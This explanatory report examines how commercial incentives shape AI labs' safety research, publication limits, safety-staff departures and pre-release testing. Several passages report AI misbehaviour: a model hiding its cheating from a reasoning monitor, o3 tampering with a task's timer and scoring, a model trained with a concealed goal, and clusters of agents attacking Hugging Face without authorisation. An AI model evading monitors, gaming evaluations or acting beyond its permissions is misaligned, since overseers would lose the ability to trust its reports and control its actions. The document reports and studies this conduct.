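| Topic | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer illegal answers | Much more helpful chatbots |
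| Model organisms | 1 | Could alarm the public | Could prompt new rules and lawsuits | Very little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Hard to know whom to blame for a failure | Hard to write rules for | Growing as agents spread |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little public attention | Too speculative to require | None for current models |
| Control | 0 | Noticed mainly by experts | No known rules | Lets a lab use models it doesn't fully trust |

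Safety by design means replacing today's methods with ones that are safer from the start, for example by proving mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits.

Companies have a legal incentive not to study model organisms. If a company's own research shows how its products could be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong, so the company may be better off not knowing about the risks.

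Delaney and colleagues expected the labs to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). In research on human feedback, they thought companies would favour techniques that were nearly ready to use over speculative ones such as debate between AI systems.

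### How the forecast held up

No one seems to have sorted the labs' later papers by the same topics, so the forecast can only be checked against individual publications.

The forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms. It allowed for Anthropic continuing this research, which Anthropic's staff had pioneered, but OpenAI took up similar work too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it, and three did. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad answers in a narrow subject for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that the models then misbehaved much more broadly, and looked inside them for the cause.

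One possible reason for the error is that publicity about misbehaving models improved labs' reputations, as Anthropic's warnings about its own technology seem to have done. In that case, commercial incentives favored this research. Or researchers may have cared enough about the problem to pursue it despite commercial incentives. Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, partly because they thought companies might become more driven by profit.

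Work on control increased, as expected. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had a weaker model read the reasoning that a stronger one wrote down while solving programming tasks. This was a good way to catch the stronger model cheating. But when they penalised it for suspicious reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intentions. The result is inconvenient but useful for safety, because it shows developers the danger of an obvious quick fix. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also makes monitoring and restricting models a second line of defence in case training fails.

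Commercial incentives could explain this growth well, because a company whose agents write code and run experiments benefits from being able to use a model it doesn't fully trust.

The forecast was more accurate about multi-agent safety. Strauss and colleagues found safety research on AI agents "notably absent" from company work up to March 2025, even though applications were booming. DeepMind's 2025 plan concentrated on misuse and misalignment, and set aside harms that arise from interactions among many people or AI systems. Then in July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the attack as one of a series of unauthorised actions by clusters of agents. When all the agents belong to one company, there is little doubt about whom to blame, so labs now have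 a stronger reason than the forecast assumed to study how their own agents behave in groups.

The prediction about safety by design also looks right, since all three labs still build their main models with deep learning. Public money has gone to this topic instead, including £59 million that the UK government's research agency ARIA had committed by 2024 to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

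### Companies compared with universities

Judging whether companies' choice of topics is unusual requires a comparison with researchers elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, by searching for keywords and then having a language model check the matches.

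Companies concentrated their research on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did much more of the influential work on bias. Only four papers in the database covered moderating and filtering product outputs. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect research on how AI systems behave and what effects they have once people are using them, because the findings could hurt sales or invite lawsuits.

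Their main evidence is that only 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) touched on high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. But the universities' share was 6% (217 of 3,578). These counts credit each institution only for its own authors. To match the universities' rate, the companies would have needed about 26 more papers, or roughly one more per company per year.

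The profit motive can't explain why the universities' share was almost as low, since universities don't sell chatbots. At most, it explains the difference of less than two percentage points between the universities and the companies. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

The topics where companies and universities differ are more informative. These rates come from dividing the counts for each topic by the total number of papers:

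| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which customers want, and only a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. That fits the argument from incentives. The gap in medicine has a more innocent explanation, though, because many universities have medical schools and AI labs don't. Flattery and persuasion should be the hardest test for a company that profits when people keep using its chatbot, but companies covered them about as often as universities did. (No paper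 in the set, from either group, covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.)

The counts are also rough. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "financial" and "hospital", so a paper on using AI to predict share prices could count as research on a high-risk area. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were in their safety category. The search would also miss a paper on manipulative chatbots if it used none of the chosen words. Given these errors, a difference between 4% and 6% isn't strong evidence.

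A better argument for blaming the companies is that they have records of what happens when millions of people use their products, while outside researchers mostly have to work from public tests, news reports and a few collections of chats. If universities publish little because they lack data, and companies publish little even though they have it, similar percentages reflect different failures. Strauss and colleagues make this point about access, but they also blame the belief that the gravest danger is a future catastrophe caused by the model itself. A donor-funded lab whose staff held that belief might neglect present-day products just as much.

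### When a better safety score only means a better model

Working on a safety topic doesn't guarantee progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting general improvements in AI as advances in safety. The researchers, several of whom were at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond the gains that come with more capable models.

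The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. That one combination captured about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used it as each model's capability score.

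They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Without ties, this measure, Spearman's correlation, is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. If the safety ranking were exactly reversed, it would be −100%.

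| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
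| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four benchmarks are about as closely tied to general ability as an ability test would be. A lab could train a larger model, report a higher score on one of them and call this safety progress, even if it had done no safety research. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind had used one such test, a version of a bias benchmark with a correlation of 76.8%, as a safety metric.

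The correlation suggests what is likely to improve without special effort, but it doesn't show how important a problem is or whether a benchmark is good. Suppose increasing a model's size alone would have raised its safety score from 50 to 60, and a lab's new, larger model scores 62. Only the last 2 points are evidence that the lab's safety research helped.

This matters most for safety research that also has commercial value, such as RLHF. Human feedback was the labs' largest safety topic up to mid-2024, and scores on tests of human preference rise closely with capability because people prefer competent answers. Safety researchers have more reason to study the areas where safety correlates negatively with capability, such as flattery, which tended to be worse in more capable models. Commercial pressure may not fix that, because many users like being agreed with.

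Differences in chat training can't fully explain the correlation between safety and capability scores. Richer labs may have trained their models better on both, which would produce a correlation even if the safety benchmarks measured something distinct from capability. But Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which haven't had the usual chat training, and the correlations were still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

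A comparison across models also can't rule out that a particular technique makes a given model safer. The right test is to apply the technique and see whether it improves safety more than capability. The most capable models in the 2024 analysis, such as Llama-3 70B, are now far behind the frontier, so the exact correlations may have changed.

### Limits on publishing

Labs have restricted publication since the chatbot race began. In early 2023, Google decided that its researchers could release AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to a Washington Post report cited in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended secrecy on different grounds, saying that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly because AI would eventually become too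 powerful for that to be wise.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder still. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

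The reported six-month embargo only delays papers, and it wasn't aimed at safety papers, which DeepMind kept publishing afterwards. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a more serious allegation from researchers, that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models in a bad light. Counting papers can't detect this, because a lab could replace an embarrassing paper with a harmless one.

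The researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A simple commercial motive is harder to see here, since publishing it would have embarrassed a competitor. DeepMind might have feared retaliation from OpenAI, or wanted to avoid helping people exploit the flaws.

Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, described in a farewell message to colleagues a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting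 Into AI Advocacy*.

OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope, and that the team's work covered disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects. He said OpenAI was more than a research institution because it put AI into the world, so people expected it to take responsibility for the results. He also called on the company to "build the solutions", according to an excerpt in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

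Kwon's memo doesn't settle the dispute. A company could reasonably want its economists to propose remedies along with bad news, but if they can't publish bad news until they have a remedy, much of it will never come out. The evidence against OpenAI consists mainly of anonymous accounts and one man's description of his job, and the published excerpts don't identify a paper that the company blocked. Most of this economic research falls outside safety research as defined here, but it is still relevant because a company that hesitates to publish forecasts of job losses would have similar reasons to hesitate to publish a study of its product's dangers.

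Fortune (2024) reported an earlier dispute over a safety paper, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-authoring a paper that implicitly criticised the company. The paper was still published, so this is evidence of pressure rather than suppression.

### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Withholding research can sometimes be good for safety. Delaney and colleagues note that papers on defending models against attack can teach attackers how to get past the defences, whereas most interpretability research is fairly safe to publish. A lab acts responsibly when it keeps secret a working method for defeating its biological weapons filter. Secrecy about how to build more capable models could also help, by making it harder for less careful competitors to catch up. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*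 observed in January 2026 that companies were withholding research they might once have shared, which slowed the spread of ideas.

A lab can describe almost any secret as a precaution, so its conduct is better evidence of its motives than its explanation. A lab that fears attackers should be willing to share the details confidentially with governments and with other labs' safety teams, who need to fix the same weakness, while one that fears competitors will be especially reluctant to tell those teams. Putting an idea into a product doesn't make it safer to publish, so Google's 2023 rule of waiting until then was clearly about commercial advantage. DeepMind's six-month embargo also looks commercial, although six months could give a lab time to repair a flaw. Hiding a product's poor results is the hardest kind of withholding to defend, because it protects neither the public nor a technical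 secret.

The same conflict arises when labs invite outsiders to examine their models. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. But two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside them could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors.

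Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. Readers would then at least know that something important was missing.

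Changes short of suppression can matter too. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which summarises the Reuters investigation, says that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions survived. If so, the changes did limited damage, though emphasis can affect how seriously readers take a conclusion.

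Trade secrets and safety information overlap most in model architecture, the internal design of an AI system. A better design can put a lab ahead of its competitors but also make the model's reasoning impossible for people to follow. The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in September 2026 said they had warned the company about such designs. OpenAI's research leaders agreed with them that keeping frontier models open to monitoring requires an industry-wide commitment. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. Without those details, METR's staff can test how well current monitoring works but will have trouble judging whether the next design would defeat it.

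## Resignations, dismissals and disbanded teams

Papers and headcounts show little about how much weight a lab gives its safety researchers, but some researchers who left have described it publicly. Their accounts are not fully reliable, because they saw only part of the company, many left angry or frightened, and the company often can't or won't answer in detail. Commentators also later drew conclusions that differ from what the researchers said.

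### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities (Fortune, 2024). His statements are the most direct evidence that commercial work crowded out safety research, because he ran a safety team, blamed products and said the team lacked compute. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and promised to do it.

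Sutskever left the same week. He didn't publicly blame a dispute over safety, as Infobae notes, but many people assumed there was one, and they may be right. He had been on the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and he soon founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to avoid the distraction of commercial products at first.

OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere. An article in Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint supports a narrower conclusion, that safety was losing attention and chips to products. OpenAI could have underfunded safety work while still sincerely worrying about the danger.

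Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August. He had left that spring because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Fortune (2024) named ten of those who left, including Leike and Sutskever. Kokotajlo and four others who left in the first half of the year bring the total to 15. If these 15 were nearly half the staff, the original group had slightly more than 30 people. That size is plausible, but nobody has published a list of those who stayed.

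The list of departures doesn't show why people left. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder on that list, said he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and hands-on technical work, not because OpenAI had failed to support alignment research.

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024. His AGI Readiness team had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, treated his exit as part of a series. Brundage gave milder reasons than Leike, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI split up his team and said it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry.

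At least one more researcher left OpenAI because of that closure. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, told colleagues that his exit and the end of the team had prompted her to go, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, left at about the same time. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he called the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025).

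### Agreements that kept people quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Vox reported that month that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that those who signed could not mention the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

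Such terms may have kept William Saunders from explaining why he left OpenAI. He quit the Superalignment team in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked him why. That July he said OpenAI was putting "newer, shinier products" first, a remark that Landymore recalls in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* without naming him. But he may simply have needed time to decide what to say.

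Anthropic had put similar promises into some severance agreements. One of its founders acknowledged this in July 2024, said the company had stopped, and told people who had signed that they were free to raise safety concerns.

Because of these agreements, silence before mid-2024 is very weak evidence that people were content. Public complaints later rose, probably in part because people were now allowed to complain, so yearly counts would make conditions at the labs seem to worsen faster than they did.

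Even without a contract, equity can discourage criticism, because employees who own shares lose money if a scandal lowers the share price. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI #195*, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, pledged to donate his equity. The pledge makes his criticism harder to dismiss as self-interested, though not more accurate.

### February to July 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a group of six or seven people formed in September 2024. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, reassigned the members and made their leader, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist". The team mainly helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission, which is closer to communication than to alignment research, so its closure was less of a loss to safety research than its name suggests.

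Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week and explained why in The New York Times. She had worked on questions such as how people should access and pay for AI. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* quotes her warning that OpenAI was testing advertising in ChatGPT, where users had confided about their health, relationships and work. She compared the company's path to Facebook's, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly and to keep private conversations from advertisers.

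Hitzig's reason concerned only how OpenAI planned to make money, and she didn't allege that it had taken resources from safety research. OpenAI's promise to keep conversations from advertisers doesn't fully answer her objection. The company would still have a reason to make ChatGPT harder to stop using, since more use means more advertisements.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic the same week is much harder to interpret. He had led its Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had studied both chatbots' tendency to flatter users and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his letter, he said that the world was in peril, and not only from AI, and that it was hard "to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to study poetry.

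Commentators took Sharma's resignation as a sign that Anthropic was giving up its principles to compete. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* suggests this too, but the passages it quotes from his letter weaken the case. Sharma wrote that he had seen how hard it is to act on one's values, in himself, in the organisation and in society. He said Anthropic employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but didn't say that the pressures were commercial or give an example. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason, yet attributes his exit, Hitzig's and those of two xAI co-founders to the same conflict between safety and revenue. Only Hitzig's statement clearly supports that explanation.

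In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company put safety and research under one vice-president. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places the change in a long series of safety departures and team closures. Chloé Bakalar, who led work on AI ethics, also left that year. She had argued that no single person should be an AI developer's moral centre, but Infobae points out that she didn't direct this at Altman.

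### Warnings from Anthropic

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

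Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two Anthropic safety researchers who stayed at the company agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

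Most of the testimony comes from people who left, and they may have been unusually unhappy. The statements by Hubinger and Marks are valuable because both men had stayed. They confirmed the danger and the pressure to continue, but neither said that products had taken resources from his own research.

Coxon's post also seems to have had an effect. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives both endorsed slowing down. The post can't have been the only cause, since METR had recently published its report on the Hugging Face attack. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that such pressure works partly because labs fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, making it harder to hire and keep talent. If he is right, competition for scarce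 researchers gives safety-minded employees bargaining power.

In November, Shaya Zarkesh made a more detailed criticism in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He had joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, then led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing. He argues roughly that if Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals, keeping it ahead is good for the world, so almost any precaution that might endanger its lead looks harmful. In his account, staff also have a reason to think badly of their competitors, because if OpenAI turned out to be just as careful, Anthropic would have less excuse for speeding up AI.

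This mechanism requires competition but not greed, since an idealistic employee who owned no shares could reason the same way. Zarkesh offers only a few examples, such as Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. He also credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. As a critic, he has little reason to exaggerate this, so his account is fairly good evidence that resources can also move towards safety.

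### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's dismissals

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models. He oversaw reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging whether a model is too risky to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In October 2026 he announced his resignation in The Atlantic. He had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

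He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected to learning from successive releases, an approach OpenAI had defended in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that it made regular failures inevitable and that the failures were growing along with the models' abilities. He wanted the labs to run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

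OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. That is true of some models in 2026, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint about ordinary launches. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also blamed a culture of extreme confidence among people who had succeeded through it. Such a culture could exist in a lab with no customers, though commercial success would reinforce it.

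His essay appeared days after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak worked on safety and the others on alignment. OpenAI had begun investigating a leak after The Information published a story on 1 September about a technique that made its Astra model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of passing on the secret. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, and was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. He denies leaking anything.

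The two sides agree on little else:

| | What the researchers say | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Korbak heard that he had used unsanctioned channels to contact an outsider; Wang heard that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email | They broke clear policies on sensitive information |
| Confidential material | They never shared any with people outside the company | There was a serious breach of trust beyond what their public letter describes |
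| Disappearing messages on Signal | Leaders cited them as a reason for dismissing Korbak and Balesni; Korbak calls them normal security practice | OpenAI hadn't approved Signal, but its use wasn't the only reason |
| Link to safety | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

Most of these accounts come from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's claim about the wider breach is from a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, and Balesni's belief is from Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

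All three had publicly criticised AI development for weeks while working at OpenAI, which counts in the company's favour. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Korbak as saying he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. But Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood, so talking to them was part of his job. OpenAI's explanation of Wang's case is also confusing, because its spokeswoman said the company had no problem with her access to the email itself. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Balesni has since said that part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

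OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* identified them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Aschenbrenner later said he had removed sensitive details from a document on preparing for AGI before showing it to outside researchers. Balesni says he took the same precaution with a proposal he shared with Greenblatt. Safety researchers often want advice from outsiders, and asking for it is riskier when their employer has valuable trade secrets.

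The dismissals could harm safety research whatever the motive. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its safety work from inside. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish findings based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. Zvi adds that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Such assessments would be much less useful if employees were afraid to talk to the assessors.

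### How many blamed commerce

The table sorts the 15 resignations described so far by the main reason each person gave. It leaves out the five dismissals.

| Stated reason | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Products, advertising or the pace of launches | Leike, Saunders, Hitzig, Robinson | 4 |
| The race between labs | Adler, Coxon, Zarkesh | 3 |
| Distrust of how OpenAI would handle AGI | Kokotajlo | 1 |
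| Changes at the company, or a wish for independence | Brundage, Campbell | 2 |
| Personal, unclear or not given | Sutskever, Schulman, Sharma, Heidecke, Bakalar | 5 |

Four people clearly blamed commerce. Adding those who blamed the race brings the total to seven, or nearly half, but this assumes that the race is commercial. Labs race for customers, but also because they distrust each other and want to reach AGI first. Donor-funded labs might race too, as Armstrong and colleagues' model allows. Several of the other statements, including Robinson's, also express fear of the technology, so the categories overlap.

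Only four of the seven were safety researchers: Leike, Saunders, Adler and Robinson. Coxon and Zarkesh worked on making models more capable, and Hitzig worked on policy and economics. Coxon and Zarkesh can describe pressure inside Anthropic, but they aren't examples of a safety team losing staff.

These 15 people also aren't a random sample. Their departures made the news, and a departure is more newsworthy when someone leaves over a disagreement with the company than when they leave for personal reasons. All 15 came from OpenAI or Anthropic. City AM reports that senior safety staff have also left Google DeepMind and xAI but names none of them, so we can't tell from the table whether DeepMind's researchers are happier or just less likely to speak publicly.

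### Ordinary turnover

People leave every company, so a list of departures means little without a normal departure rate to compare it with. No lab publishes that rate for its safety staff. Zarkesh writes that not many people leave Anthropic, but this is only an impression. The best company-wide figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks online career profiles. It estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

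If people leave at a steady pace, OpenAI's two-year retention rate of 67% implies that about 18% leave each year (0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67). At that rate, a group of 31 would lose five or six people in a year. The AGI safety group lost about 15 in roughly eight months. SignalFire's rate covers all kinds of staff and a somewhat different period, but the gap is too large for ordinary turnover to explain. Part of the gap may exist because people often follow a respected leader out, as Campbell followed Brundage.

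For 2026, however, the same comparison can't show whether safety researchers were leaving unusually fast, because most people who leave evidently say nothing in public. If OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, the rough figure in Mentat's summary, about 36 would leave in a year of ordinary turnover. The cases above include only five people from its safety teams: Heidecke, Robinson and the three who were dismissed. Anthropic's turnover rate works out at about 11% a year, or 13 of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted, and only a few of those who left, including Sharma, made the news.

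Growth would also make public resignations much more common, even if nobody's opinion of the company changed. At an attrition rate of 11% a year, Anthropic would have lost about nine people annually when it had 85 employees, and would lose nearly 600 with 5,300. Commercial staff leave too. Infobae cites a count of at least 14 senior people at OpenAI who left or cut back their roles in 2026, including the heads of operations, revenue and marketing.

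### Where the people and the work went

Leike went to Anthropic, where he said he would continue several lines of the Superalignment team's research, including how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Schulman joined him there but left within months. Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, moved the other way in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. These moves shift safety research from one company to another, so the field doesn't lose it and may even gain if the new employer provides more compute.

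Others left the industry for non-profits or government. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Brundage founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and Campbell joined one that studies whether AI systems could have welfare. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, moved to the British government's AI Safety Institute.

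Most of this work can be done without owning a frontier model. Leike and Schulman, whose research depends heavily on such models, chose another lab. With so few people this could be chance, but it fits Kaplan's argument that safety research is limited by access to frontier models. It also suggests that a researcher who objects to commercialization may have to either work at a different commercial lab or change research topics.

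OpenAI continued safety research after it disbanded the Superalignment team. The Future of Life Institute counted far more safety papers from OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Work on some of the 2024 papers probably began before the team closed, so the count probably overstates the research done afterwards. OpenAI kept studying whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, but it no longer had a team with its own deadline and a promised share of compute.

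The July 2026 merger went further in the same direction and ran against Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep hard-to-measure work separate. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive now runs both research and safety. During the Hugging Face inquiry, that executive, Mia Glaese, wanted to make sure that METR's staff couldn't see OpenAI's trade secrets, while Korbak worried that the staff would get too little access.

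Infobae argues that a merger like this can build safeguards into a model from the start or weaken the people meant to question the pace, and that what matters is whether those people can still stop a launch. They did so at least once, on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, by then its head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests and had been more deceptive. However, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny at the time, and it released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

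## Records of testing before release

William Saunders, one of the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, also complained that the company rushed its safety work to meet launch dates. Safety research can change what a lab sells most directly through testing before release, so if competition has weakened that influence, the effect should appear in the records of this testing.

Testing also produces new research. Before releasing its o3 model in April 2025, OpenAI found that o3 made up facts in 33% of its answers on a test about people, twice the rate of the earlier o1 model. OpenAI reported this in o3's system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its safety tests, and wrote that more research was needed to find the cause. METR, an outside tester, found that o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one task, for example by altering the timer so that a slow program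 looked fast. Less than two months after o3's release, METR published an article about this kind of cheating in several recent models.

### What happens before a release

Staff at the lab run dangerous-capability evaluations on checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Outside testers usually get one or more checkpoints too. If the tests reveal a danger, the lab adds a safeguard, such as a filter or further training, and repeats the tests to check whether it works. Senior staff review the results and decide whether to launch, and the lab describes the tests in the system card.

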